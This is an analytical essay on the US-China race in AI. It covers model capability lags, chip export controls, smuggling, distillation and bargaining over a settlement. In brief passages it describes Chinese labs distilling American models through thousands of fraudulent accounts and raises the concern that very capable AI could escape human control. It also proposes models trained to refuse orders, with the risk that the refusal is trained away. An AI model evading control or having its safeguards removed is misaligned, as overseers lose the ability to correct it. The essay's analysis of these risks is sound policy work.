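In May 2026, Anthropic estimated that American models were "at least several months" ahead of the best Chinese ones, but acknowledged that such estimates were uncertain. Later that year, IFP estimated the lead at about 8 months. Most direct measurements compare open-weight models with closed models, which users can access only through the developer. These comparisons roughly indicate the gap between the two countries because Chinese developers publish the best open-weight models.

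In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) used an index of general ability from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. For each open-weight model, he found the first day on which a publicly available closed model had scored as well. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with a score of 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that score 93 days earlier. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot released the weights on 4 November. It grows by a day every day until someone publishes a better open-weight model, so the figure depends on the date of measurement. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

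Using its own index, Epoch AI found an average lag of four months since January 2026, compared with three months in an earlier estimate. The measured lag also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, a LessWrong forum analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of 4 to 6 months on tests whose questions are public and 8 to 10 months on private ones. One likely reason is that developers tune their models, deliberately or not, to tests they can see. If so, public scores understate the lag.

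Estimates of the lag in hacking ability, which matters more militarily than an overall index does, are similar. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GLM-5.2, which Z.AI released in June 2026. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models from four months earlier on 70 short tasks. On simulated attacks against a whole company network, it matched a closed model almost seven months older, though AISI considers this weaker evidence because it has few such simulations. For most of 2025, AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months. By October 2026, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* was reporting a lag of 6 to 7 months for the newer GLM-5.3 on Epoch AI's cyber index.

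All these comparisons leave out the stronger models that American companies keep to themselves, and Anthropic observes that Chinese companies are starting to hold back their best models too. The true gap could therefore be larger or smaller than the published figures. Pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training, could partly solve this problem because any developer could publish it without releasing the model. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has published this measure, and Kaplan responded with Anthropic's figures. However, it does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code.

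A lag in months also needs to be converted into a difference in ability. The Decoder reports that Lyptus Research measures hacking skill by how long a human expert would need for the hardest tasks a model can do. By this measure, skill has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, and open-weight models were about 5.7 months behind. A model that far behind can handle tasks about half as long as the leading model can. That is a real advantage for the leader, but much smaller than the lead the coalition argument assumes.

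### From better models to power

Amodei's comparison of marines with swordsmen assumed a three-year gap. That is more than four times IFP's estimate of the present gap, and longer than either Anthropic or IFP thinks policy could produce. The comparison gets stronger if AI research accelerates, because a year could then bring several years' worth of progress at today's pace. Without that acceleration, the coalition would be bargaining from a shorter lead, and Amodei has not offered a similar illustration of what that lead would mean.

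Others doubt that even a large lead in models would settle a conflict. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States cannot stop developing AI while China continues, but he finds Amodei's warnings about Chinese dominance more asserted than demonstrated. He asks whether a given advantage works outside a benchmark, whether it defeats the other side's countermeasures, whether its owner can deploy it at scale and whether it will outlast the next model release. A Chinese system that could break into American weapons while American systems could neither detect it nor recover would meet these tests.

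Manufacturing and energy are his plainest examples. Even with a better model, somebody has to obtain the minerals, build the factories, train the units and move the equipment to the front. China is strong in some of these areas. By IFP's figures, it generated more than twice as much electricity as the United States last year and added more than 430 gigawatts of wind and solar capacity in 2025. Amodei would probably reply that the AI workforce would work on these problems too, since he assigns part of it to drone manufacture. But IFP cites an American government finding that a new transmission line takes about ten years on average to plan, permit and build. AI might shorten that a great deal, but the work could still take longer than a lead of 9 or even 24 months.

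Governments can field new software faster than new hardware. Anthropic thinks a government could put a new ability to choose targets, find software flaws or coordinate a drone swarm into service within weeks, which is plausible where the equipment already exists. A 9-month lead may therefore be too short to build a fleet but long enough for a campaign of cyberattacks. Defenders can also use those months to fix flaws. Anthropic reports that Firefox's developers, with access to its Mythos Preview model, fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025.

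Price and adoption can also offset a gap between models. On tasks that both models solved every time, AISI found that Anthropic's Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek's V4-Pro cost $0.28. A country that uses a slightly worse model in every factory and ministry could gain more from AI than one that uses a better model in only a few. Anthropic's unfavourable scenario for 2028 depends on this possibility, which is a problem for any plan that relies mainly on staying ahead in model capability.

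Nuclear weapons also limit how decisive a lead in AI can be. China has hundreds of warheads, and a government that can still retaliate after an attack can threaten terrible damage even if its drones are poor. To remove that threat, the leader would need AI good enough to find or disable nearly all of the other side's missiles and submarines, and enough confidence in it to risk losing several cities if it failed. Estimates of a lead in months don't show when the leader would reach that point.

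Political will matters as well. The United States had overwhelming technical superiority in Afghanistan and still left in 2021, after twenty years, with the Taliban back in power. Most wars are limited, and the stronger side commits only as much as it thinks its aims are worth. Autonomous weapons might weaken this objection by reducing the number of soldiers killed. But in a conflict over its own survival, the Chinese government would probably accept much heavier losses than the coalition's voters would.

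Sufficiently capable AI might overcome any of these limits, but Bauschard argues that an AI powerful enough to outweigh factories, energy and alliances might not stay under American control either. Amodei's essays warn that such systems could escape human control, but Bauschard argues that Amodei treats them as obedient tools of ordinary states when he discusses China. A lead that large is useful to a coalition only if its members can control the systems that provide it.

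## Denying chips to rivals and other non-members

Chips are the part of a lead in AI that governments can control most directly, and almost every coalition plan relies on chip denial.

### The links in the chain

The simplest step is to refuse to sell the finished chip. Exporters apply for a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, and BIS can refuse. The rules define a restricted chip mostly by its performance, so designers have an incentive to make chips that fall just below the threshold, as Nvidia did with the H20 for China.

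A country that cannot buy AI chips can try to make them, but this requires high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacks of memory chips mounted beside the processor. AI models move huge quantities of numbers in and out of memory, so a fast processor with slow memory is idle much of the time. China cannot yet make high-bandwidth memory at scale, and in December 2024 the United States began to require a licence for sending it there.

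Chipmaking machines are even harder to replace. The most advanced lithography machines use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and China has never been able to buy one. Older machines use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light, which has a longer wavelength. A factory can print fine patterns with them by exposing the same layer several times, but each extra pass takes time and adds defects, which leaves fewer working chips per wafer. China has many DUV machines and still buys from ASML, which expects China to provide about 20 per cent of its revenue this year.

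These machines also need spare parts, software updates and visits from the manufacturer's engineers. If the visits stop, output falls over the following months. Withholding service is therefore one of the few ways a coalition can take back some of the production capacity it has already sold.

Chinese companies can also rent chips in other countries over the internet instead of importing them. This was mostly legal until November 2026, because American export law covered the sale of chips but not their remote use. Anthropic cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their flagship models in South-East Asian data centres on chips they could not have imported.

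Because of the foreign direct product rule, American law covers most of the chip supply chain, even though much of it lies abroad. The rule applies American export law to an item made in another country if American technology or software was used to make the item or the factory equipment that produced it. Nearly every advanced chip factory uses American tools, so a South Korean company with no American owners can need permission from Washington to send memory chips from South Korea to China. Few companies risk defying the rule, since they could lose access to American tools.

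The rules also apply to foundries, the factories that make chips to other companies' designs. Because a Chinese designer might order an AI chip and describe it as something else, a foundry must presume that an advanced chip is restricted unless the designer has approved status or the foundry can show otherwise.

### From October 2022 to December 2026

The Biden administration imposed the first broad controls in October 2022, cutting China off from high-end AI chips such as Nvidia's A100. In October 2023, the Commerce Department extended the controls to other processors built on the same architectures (Becher 2025, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*). Controls on memory came next. The AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system, followed in January 2025, but the Trump administration withdrew it before it took effect.

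The Trump administration tightened the controls and then loosened them. In April 2025 it stopped sales of the H20 to China, but it allowed them again three months later, after heavy lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. It then announced it would take 15 per cent of the revenue from those sales. In December 2025 it agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy the H200, a much stronger chip, with the United States taking 25 per cent of the proceeds. In January 2026, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026), BIS began to review licences for the H200 and similar chips case by case.

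Policy shifted again in November 2026, after a scandal at Nvidia. Jensen Huang briefly resigned over a relationship with Alice Huang, a former executive of the Singapore company Megaspeed. The American government suspects Megaspeed of helping China obtain restricted chips and Alice Huang of spying for China. Beijing denies the spying allegation. Reuters reported in *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026) that within days, lawmakers were pressing for at least four bills on chip exports, and Chinese AI companies were trying to rent Nvidia-powered computing capacity abroad before the rules changed.

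Since 19 November, BIS has required a licence for controlled chips in any data centre that provides "significant" computing power to a company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in China or another country under an American arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters also need a licence to export advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because of the risk that the chips will be re-exported to China. Buyers with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter reports the sale, so an American cloud company can expand in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian one. The rule also leaves foundries fewer ways to show that a chip from an unapproved designer is harmless.

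BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written and directed the Commerce Department's rule, which is unusual. At the time, lawmakers were accusing Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick of weak enforcement.

Congress may soon put stricter controls into law. On 3 December, Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval the sponsors needed, agreed to add three bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. The AI OVERWATCH Act would ban sales to China of chips as good as Blackwell, the Nvidia generation after the H200, the Chip Security Act would make exporters track chips, and the MATCH Act would push allies to restrict chipmaking equipment (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). As of 5 December 2026, none is law.

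| Link | In force on 5 December 2026 | What the defence bill would add |
|---|---|---|
| Finished chips | Licence needed for China; H200-class chips reviewed case by case | No Blackwell-class sales to China for at least 18 months; 30 days for Congress to block licences for other advanced chips; tracking or stock checks for exported chips |
| Chipmaking machines | American licences for American tools; Dutch and Japanese controls on their own companies' tools | 150 days for allies to match American controls, with wider American controls to follow |
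| Servicing | American citizens and companies need a licence to support advanced Chinese factories | Companies such as ASML need American permission to service restricted tools in China |
| Remote access | Licence needed for data centres that provide significant compute to Chinese-owned companies | A legal basis in statute for limits on remote access |

An earlier draft of the MATCH Act would have banned servicing of restricted machines outright. Several European governments still object to the bill, and Xinhua, China's state news agency, highlighted their objections in *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026), a summary of Politico's reporting.

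The law also allows Nvidia to sell more to China than it now does. The company has stopped selling H200s under licence and has told investors to expect no revenue from China, though it earned $2.4 billion there from less advanced chips in the three months to October. A change in one company's policy can therefore matter as much as a change in the law.

### How much the controls have achieved

Advocates of denial often cite a forecast that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce 4 per cent of Nvidia's total computing power in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. They also often cite an estimate of an 11-fold American advantage in compute. Anthropic's paper takes both figures from other studies and explains little of their methods, so readers cannot check the underlying assumptions from the paper alone.

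The Huawei figures come from a comparison of the two companies' product roadmaps, so they describe planned output, and either company could miss its plan. The comparison uses total processing performance, which multiplies the number of operations a chip can do per second by the length of the numbers it works on. This measure leaves out memory speed and how well thousands of chips work together, both of which affect how much useful work a cluster can do.

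Huawei's output could be growing even as its percentage falls. If Nvidia's output grew 2.5-fold in a year, which is Epoch AI's estimate for growth in total AI computing capacity, a fall from 4 to 2 per cent would still mean that Huawei produced 25 per cent more than before.

A rough calculation shows how much China gains from foreign chips. Suppose that the United States gets 72 per cent of Nvidia's output, which is its share of the world's AI compute according to Epoch AI, and that China has only what Huawei makes. The United States would then add 18 times as much compute as China in 2026 and 36 times as much in 2027, without counting the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves. Yet Epoch AI's count of all the compute added since 2022 gives a ratio of only about 7. Part of the difference arises because Huawei has Chinese competitors and because the count includes years in which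 China could legally buy more foreign chips, but much of it must come from foreign chips that China bought or smuggled in. If the controls kept all foreign chips out of China, the ratio could be more than twice as high. At the 24-fold annual growth in effective compute used earlier, though, moving from a ratio of 7 to 18 would add less than four months to the American lead.

The 11-fold estimate is a forecast of what would happen if Washington strengthened its restrictions. It supports tightening the controls, but it cannot show that the existing ones have worked. That would require knowing how much compute China would have had without them, and the controls are not the only reason it has less compute. Anthropic itself observes that Chinese developers lack the revenue and capital to pay for frontier compute.

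The best evidence that the controls slow China down comes from the companies affected. Executives at leading Chinese laboratories have named the shortage of compute as a chief constraint on their models and have blamed export controls for it. One executive at a large Chinese cloud company called the effect of access to restricted American chips "huge, really huge". The executives want to buy chips, so they have a reason to stress the shortage, but their statements contradict those of Chinese officials and state media, who tend to call the controls futile. Chinese companies have also smuggled servers and rented data centres in Malaysia, which they would hardly bother to do if they could do as well with Chinese chips.

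### Smuggling

Huang told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December that he believed smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman and Feldman, *Jensen Huang hearing*, 2026). The admission matters because Nvidia benefits commercially when people believe the controls on its products work. In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he said he had not believed Megaspeed was diverting chips, and that no company could stop smuggling alone.

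Nobody knows how many chips have reached China illegally, but one prosecution suggests the possible scale. American prosecutors charged a co-founder of Supermicro, a server manufacturer, and two other people with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. At the price Scher and colleagues give for H100s, that sum would buy around 80,000 of them. The number of chips in these servers depends on the chip model and the cost of the other components, and the charges alone don't prove that the diversion happened. Still, a single smuggling ring on that scale could supply a serious frontier developer.

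Smuggling is hard to stop because chips are small and valuable, and most pass through a chain of resellers. A shipment can leave the United States legally and become illegal two sales later. BIS then has to trace it in countries where the agency has few staff and no police powers.

Tracking would shift some of this work from inspectors to the chip. In one proposed method, a trusted server sends the chip a message, which the chip signs with a secret key and returns. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply that arrives after 10 milliseconds must have come from within about 1,000 kilometres. A chip in Beijing could not pass for one in Singapore if the server were in Singapore. A smuggler could still disconnect the chip, but the authorities would know from the missing reply which customer to ask. Nvidia has written software called Fleet Intelligence that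 can track processors, and on 30 November it announced that it would require customers outside the United States that rent out AI chips to use it. The requirement does not cover chips already sold to other kinds of buyer.

Remote access is easier to police than smuggling, because a data centre stays in one place and bills its customers, but the operator has to know who those customers are. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) records Senator Scott's concern about Chinese developers using chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. The November rule deals with Chinese ownership, which a developer might hide behind a local company with local directors. A licensing system for data centres would then face the same difficulty as one for chips.

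### Copying by distillation

Distillation gives a developer some of the benefit of another company's chips without the chips themselves. The developer sends a strong model a very large number of questions and trains its own model to imitate the answers, which doesn't require the strong model's weights. Good examples of how to solve hard problems are expensive to make, but the developer can get them this way for the price of using the strong model.

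American developers forbid competitors to distill their models and try to block it, so the practice involves deception. Anthropic describes Chinese laboratories opening thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect outputs. It also quotes Chinese sources, which are stronger evidence here than the complaints of the affected companies. An article in a state-owned outlet called distillation the "back door" on which Chinese laboratories depend, and a former ByteDance researcher described it as a shortcut that saves them from building their own sources of training data.

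Export controls on chips can limit distillation only indirectly, since a laboratory still needs a minimum of compute to train on the outputs it collects. American developers can act more directly by checking customers' identities, limiting suspicious accounts and sharing information with each other, so that a customer banned by one cannot simply move to another. Anthropic also wants Congress to make clear that distillation attacks are illegal, which suggests that existing law is unclear. A House committee has unanimously approved a bill on the subject.

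Distillation makes it harder for a coalition to share benefits, because the more countries and customers can use members' best models, the more places a rival can collect the models' outputs from. Members could keep their best models private, but they would lose revenue and have less to offer the countries they hoped to win over. Selling a slightly weaker model abroad is probably the better compromise. A rival could then distill only that model's capabilities, though members would give up part of their lead in adoption to protect their lead in capability.

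### China's own chips

Critics of denial argue that it helps China's chip industry. If Alibaba cannot buy from Nvidia, it has to buy from Huawei, and Huawei can use the income to improve its next chip. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, made a related argument to the Senate, that the United States is best served if the world builds its AI infrastructure on American technology. Huang has a commercial interest in this argument, but denial does send revenue to Chinese chipmakers that they can use to improve their chips.

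Anthropic replies that Beijing was already spending heavily on chips before the controls, through the Made in China 2025 programme and a national investment fund, and that its chipmakers are still far behind. This shows that China wanted to be self-sufficient anyway, but the controls may still have helped the effort. A government can pay for factories but cannot easily make its companies choose worse domestic chips, and American controls push Chinese companies to do so by restricting their access to better ones.

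Denying China finished chips creates a market for Chinese ones, while denying it chipmaking machines and memory limits how many of those chips can be made. If the coalition does both, Huawei has more customers than it can supply. The worst combination for the coalition would be to deny the chips but keep selling the machines. Current policy partly does this, since a fifth of ASML's revenue still comes from China. By this reasoning, the MATCH Act would do more for a lasting lead than the AI OVERWATCH Act, though it is also the bill that allies dislike most.

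The case for denying chips also depends on how long the acute risk period lasts. If powerful AI arrives within two or three years, a lead now is worth having even if it means a stronger Chinese chip industry in 2035. If it takes fifteen years, the coalition could use up its advantage early and then face a rival that no longer needs anything from it.

### Better algorithms

Another objection is that Chinese developers can make up for scarce chips with better methods. Anthropic answers that developing those methods takes experiments, which need chips, and that better methods multiply the value of compute without replacing it. If both sides learn a method that doubles what each chip can do, the ratio of their effective compute stays the same.

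That reply works for a contest between two countries, but less well for keeping a dangerous ability out of a rival's hands. Suppose China has an eleventh of the American compute and never gets another chip. If methods improve sixfold a year and spread to both sides, China can train a model as good as today's best American one after about 16 months (ln 11 / ln 6 = 1.34 years). American models will be better still by then, but a model that can break into a hospital network is still dangerous when a better one exists. Denial delays when a rival gets a given ability, but cannot prevent it unless methods stop improving.

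Kaplan's figure for the compute behind Anthropic's 2026 models strengthens this objection, because it suggests that chip controls limit how widely China can use a good model more than they limit its ability to train one.

### Retaliation with rare earths

China can also withhold goods that its rivals need. It refines about 90% of the world's rare earths, a group of metals used in the strong magnets inside electric motors, missiles and many industrial machines. In April 2025, during a dispute over tariffs, it began to require export licences for seven of them, and some foreign factories soon ran short of magnets. In October it announced much wider controls covering goods made abroad with even small amounts of Chinese material, much as the American rule covers chips made abroad with American tools.

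China's pressure had some effect. Lutnick linked the decision to resume H20 sales in July 2025 to an agreement over magnets, though Nvidia's lobbying is another possible explanation. After Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in South Korea that October, China suspended its newest rare-earth controls for a year, and the United States suspended a rule that would have extended its trade blacklist to the listed companies' subsidiaries. The United States gave permission to sell H200s about five weeks later.

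Supporters of denial can reply that China's advantage is easier to erode. Rare-earth ores occur in many countries, and the technology for refining them is old. Australia, the United States and others can build plants, buyers can stockpile magnets more easily than chips, and every Chinese threat gives them another reason to do so. But new mines and refineries take years, and American factories could run out of magnets in months. Until other suppliers exist, a coalition that tightens chip controls should expect China to respond, and its members should decide in advance how much disruption they will accept. Beijing has already objected to the bills in Congress, as Chow's *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (2026) reported in July 2026, when lawmakers first moved to put three of them into the defence bill.

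### Slowing a rival or bargaining with one

Denying chips to China can serve two purposes that call for different policies. A coalition that only wants to slow China down needs tight, lasting controls, and it doesn't matter much what China thinks of them. If the coalition wants to use the controls to win concessions, such as limits on dangerous AI development, China has to believe that they will stay if it refuses and end if it agrees.

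China has good reason to doubt that the chip controls would end. If the coalition thinks it is safe only while it is ahead, selling China the chips to catch up would give up that safety. The more the controls slow China, the less willing the coalition will be to lift them. Anthropic expects a large lead to give the United States leverage over Beijing on AI governance, but every measure it recommends towards China tightens restrictions, and it names no condition for relaxing any control.

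American behaviour since 2025 has also made a promise to lift the controls harder to believe. Washington loosened them in return for a share of Nvidia's revenue and as part of a trade dispute, without asking for anything on AI safety. It then tightened them again, largely because of events at an American company. A Chinese official could reasonably conclude that relief depends on politics in Washington and has little to do with what China does about AI.

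The AI OVERWATCH Act would make the threat more believable but a promise of relief less believable, because a president could no longer offer Blackwell-class chips during the ban and Congress could block other sales. The Act could still help bargaining, since relief that Congress had approved as part of an agreement would be harder for the next president to withdraw than a BIS licence.

If the coalition relaxes chip controls in return for Chinese promises, renting out compute would give it more leverage than selling chips. Chips already in China will work for years even if China breaks its promises, so the coalition would have little left to enforce them with. A data centre in Singapore or Japan could serve Chinese companies while they met agreed conditions and cut them off the same day if they stopped. The November rule requires a licence rather than imposing a ban, so Washington could allow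 such rentals without changing the law. Servicing could also be withdrawn, though the effects would take longer to appear.

China would value this kind of relief least, because the coalition could switch off the computers. That control would also make the relief safe for the coalition to offer. Beijing already warns its companies against buying American chips, and it would not want its AI industry to depend on a rival in this way. It might accept the relief for a while to supplement its own chips, but probably not as the main reward for giving up the contest at the frontier.

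Belfield's proposed Secure Chips Agreement comes closest to dealing with the problem, because an international agency would decide when a country had earned back its access to chips. China would depend less on the goodwill of one president. But it would still have to trust an agency set up by American allies, and the United States would have to accept the agency's decisions even when that meant sending its best chips to its main rival.

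## Turning a lead into a settlement

A coalition that gains a lead in AI still has to trade it for a settlement. Whether it succeeds depends on what it offers, what it asks for and whether other governments believe its promises.

### What each side would get

Amodei's June 2026 essay gives the longest list of terms. Members would get chips, and they would get new medicines sooner because they would align their approval rules (a candidate drug typically spends seven or eight years with the American or European regulator). They would also share intelligence and produce enough drones and cyberdefences to defend the whole group.

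In return, a state would adopt common rules on AI risks, help deny chips to adversaries and reject AI-powered repression. Amodei's version of these rules for the United States would require tests of large models covering cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. His safeguards against repression include closing the loophole that lets agencies buy citizens' data in bulk, and giving anyone who faces government action access to AI as capable as the government's own.

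A democracy with no frontier developer could accept most of this without giving up much, but the Chinese Communist Party would have to give up tools that help keep it in power. Amodei writes that each member would retain full authority over its own affairs, which is hard to reconcile with a rule about how members treat their own citizens.

The end state Amodei describes has changed. In his 2024 essay he looked forward to an "eternal 1991" and hoped democracies could "parlay their AI superiority into a durable advantage", a passage North (2025) reproduces in *Some extracts from Dario Amodei's 2024 essay, "Machines of Loving Grace"*. By June 2026 he wanted the whole world to join eventually, with containment of repressive regimes as the fallback. Three months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) added a third possibility, in which democratic governments coordinate with authoritarian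 ones on the speed of AI development, as far as they can verify compliance.

Only the last of these requires little of China's political system. Mark Beall, in Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*, recalls telling a counterpart in Beijing that the United States and the Soviet Union had taken more than a decade to build nuclear coordination. "That did not end well for the Soviet Union," the counterpart replied. This is one remark from one meeting, but the Soviet collapse in 1991 does make the precedent unappealing to a ruling Communist party. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argue that China will not accept a deal on pacing that leaves it permanently in second place. If they are right, China will refuse any settlement designed to give democracies a durable advantage.

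The form of the benefits matters too. Medicine, money and access to a hosted model do little to change the balance of power, but a state that the coalition asks to give up frontier development may insist on chips, model weights or a veto over the next training run, which change it a great deal. Generous payments could also backfire, because a government that expects to be paid for stopping has a reason to speed up first so that it can demand more.

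### What Atoms for Peace achieved

Amodei compares his offer to Eisenhower's. In 1953 Eisenhower proposed that the nuclear powers, including the Soviet Union, hand over some of their uranium to an international agency, which would use it for farming, medicine and electricity. The IAEA opened in 1957, but it never became the large uranium bank Eisenhower had proposed. Instead, the United States mostly made separate agreements with dozens of countries. It supplied research reactors, fuel and training, and the recipients promised to use them peacefully and usually accepted some form of inspection.

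India showed how weak such a promise could be. In the 1950s Canada gave India a research reactor, and the United States supplied heavy water for the reactor. India promised to use it peacefully but accepted no inspections. It later extracted plutonium from the reactor's fuel and in 1974 set off a nuclear explosion, which it called peaceful. The main nuclear exporters responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group to tighten their rules.

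The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, improved the bargain. States without nuclear weapons renounced them and accepted inspections in exchange for access to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise that the five recognised nuclear powers would work towards disarmament. John F. Kennedy warned in 1963 that there might be 15 to 25 nuclear powers in the 1970s, and today there are nine. Benefit sharing explains only part of the difference. American protection removed much of the reason for West Germany, Japan and South Korea to build a bomb, and Washington pressed hard on allies that tried to build one.

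Atoms for Peace did nothing to disarm the United States' main rival. The Soviet Union had tested its first atomic bomb in 1949 and a thermonuclear device four months before Eisenhower proposed the programme, and it went on building weapons. North, a British commentator, suggests the programme was a disappointment because the nuclear stand-off continued, though this is a little unfair to the part aimed at countries without the bomb. The precedent therefore supports an AI offer to countries without frontier developers much better than it supports an offer to China.

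It also shows that a promise made by the stronger side can go unfulfilled. The United States and Russia have cut their stockpiles far below their Cold War peak, but China's is now well above its Cold War size, and all five recognised nuclear powers still have nuclear weapons more than half a century after the treaty came into force. The other members had no way to make them disarm.

A company can switch off a hosted AI model in a minute, whereas India could keep its reactor. This suits the coalition because it addresses O'Keefe's concern about members that leave with the benefits, but it also makes each recipient depend every day on the provider's goodwill.

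### Why a rival might refuse a good offer

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist explanations for war*, asked why rational governments ever fight. War destroys things the two sides could have shared, so there should always be a bargain that both prefer. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a LessWrong essay that applies the theory to superintelligence, gives the example of a Strongland with an 80 per cent chance of beating Weakville. If war would cost each side 10 per cent of what is at stake, Strongland can expect 70 per cent from fighting and Weakville 10 per cent. Both would do better with any division that gives Strongland between 70 and 90 per cent.

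Fearon's explanation is that governments have private information about their strength and resolve, and reasons to lie about it, or that they cannot trust each other to keep the bargain. In the second case, known as the commitment problem, a bargain that would suit both sides fails because one of them will later be able and tempted to break it.

Powell (2006) showed that wars over a prize nobody can divide are also caused by commitment problems. Being first to superintelligence may be such a prize. Two states could draw lots, with odds that match their chances in a war, and avoid the losses of fighting. That fails only if the loser would refuse to accept the result.

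Suppose the whole value of the world after advanced AI is 1. A rival can sabotage the coalition's effort now, which is worth 0.15 to it after costs and risks, or it can stand aside in return for a promised share of 0.25. If the coalition keeps its word with probability *q*, and the rival gets nothing otherwise, standing aside is worth 0.25*q*. The rival accepts only if

0.25*q* > 0.15, so *q* > 0.6

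At *q* = 0.5, the promise is worth 0.125 and the rival chooses sabotage, although an honest deal would have left both sides better off.

The rival's confidence that the coalition will keep its promise, *q*, depends on the lead. While the rival can still do damage, it could hurt the coalition for breaking the promise. Once the lead is decisive, it could do very little, so the same advantage that makes the offer possible makes it hard to believe. A bigger promise doesn't help much. If the rival puts *q* at 0.3, the coalition has to promise more than half of everything, and few governments would believe that a state able to keep it all would hand over half.

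The rival does no better by waiting, because as the coalition pulls ahead, the value of sabotage might fall to 0.05, and the coalition could then offer a little over 0.05 instead of 0.25. A rival that foresees this has a reason to act early. The LessWrong essay describes the resulting risk of war as significant. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race (2026)* gives reasons for doubt: policymakers without direct experience of such AI are likely to dismiss it as science fiction, an attack might not eliminate the other side's programme, and going to war with a nuclear power over seemingly harmless research is hard to imagine. These reasons suggest the rival would put a low value on sabotage, which makes a deal easier to reach. But they depend partly on the rival not recognising the threat, and a coalition that advertises its lead as decisive would make the threat easier to recognise.

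### Making the promise believable

*Demonstrating Restraint (2026)* asks how the United States could credibly promise not to trample its adversaries if it gained such an advantage. If adversaries are sure that the United States will gain the advantage and use it against them, a credible promise looks hard, though perhaps feasible with a great deal of policy effort and some technical breakthroughs. More realistically, according to the paper, they will be unsure, and modest reassurance may then be enough to keep them from starting a preventive conflict. In the example, the coalition would have to raise *q* from perhaps 0.5 to 0.65, which is much easier than raising it from 0.1.

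The simplest remedy is to agree on terms early, while the rival still has something to bargain with, rather than win first and negotiate afterwards. But a later government may break the agreement. The United States left the nuclear deal with Iran in 2018, although inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to its limits. Ukraine gave up the Soviet warheads on its territory after Russia, the United States and Britain promised in 1994 to respect its borders, but Russia took Crimea in 2014.

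A third party could also hold part of the payment and release it to the rival as long as the rival keeps its side, whatever the coalition wants by then. Call the promised share *s*, the part in custody *g* and the value of sabotage *w*. The rival now accepts if *g* + *q*(*s* − *g*) > *w*, which means that

*q* > (*w* − *g*) / (*s* − *g*)

| Case | Promised share (*s*) | Part in custody (*g*) | Value of sabotage (*w*) | *q* must exceed |
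|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original offer | 0.25 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.60 |
| Larger promise | 0.40 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.38 |
| Some in custody | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.33 |
| More in custody | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 |

Moving 0.10 into custody does more than adding 0.15 to the promise. The IAEA has used custody on a small scale since 2019, keeping a reserve of reactor fuel in Kazakhstan, enough for one large power station, for members whose suppliers cut them off. A custodian for an AI settlement could hold money, company shares or chips in a neutral country. But these assets would have to be out of the coalition's reach, and a coalition with a decisive lead might be able to seize them anywhere.

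Staged exchange limits what either side can lose at one time. The rival might give up a fifth of its ability to do harm for a fifth of the promised share, then repeat. If the coalition cheats in the first round, the rival still has four fifths of its leverage, and the coalition knows it. If the coalition instead gave the rival 0.10 in advance and got nothing in return, the rival could keep it and would choose sabotage, still worth 0.15, over the remaining 0.15 discounted by *q*. After the last round the rival has no leverage left, so the last transfer ought to be something the coalition cannot take back.

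John Ikenberry's *After Victory* (2001) compares the settlements that followed great wars, including those of 1815, 1919 and 1945, and argues that a winner can gain by accepting institutions that limit its own power. Weaker states then cooperate without coercion, and the order may outlast the winner's strength. He thought democracies were better at this because outsiders can see how they make decisions and can lobby them. His best example is the United States after 1945, with NATO and the economic institutions founded at Bretton Woods.

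The partners in those institutions were mostly friendly states that wanted protection from the Soviet Union, which stayed outside the alliance. The winner also had to expect it would need its partners later. A government that believes AI will do its research, fight its wars and keep it ahead indefinitely has less reason to accept limits on its own power.

AI may offer a remedy that earlier winners lacked. The coalition could train its systems to refuse orders that break the settlement, and let the rival test them. The rival would then need to know that the coalition is using the tested model and that nobody has trained the refusal away.

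### What inspectors could check

Verification can give a government time to react if the other side breaks an agreement, though it cannot force either side to comply. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, published by Amodo, an engineering firm that builds verification equipment, suggests that technical checks might prove that a set of chips is only running models, not training them, that the model on those chips is the one that passed agreed tests, or that a training run is using agreed code and data.

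One method is to tap the cables of a rack of chips and record what goes in and out. Trusted computers then repeat a random sample of the work and compare the results. If a cheat diverts 1 per cent of the work and inspectors recheck 300 random pieces, they have a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one diverted piece (1 − 0.99^300). The inspectors would not need to take away the model or its training data.

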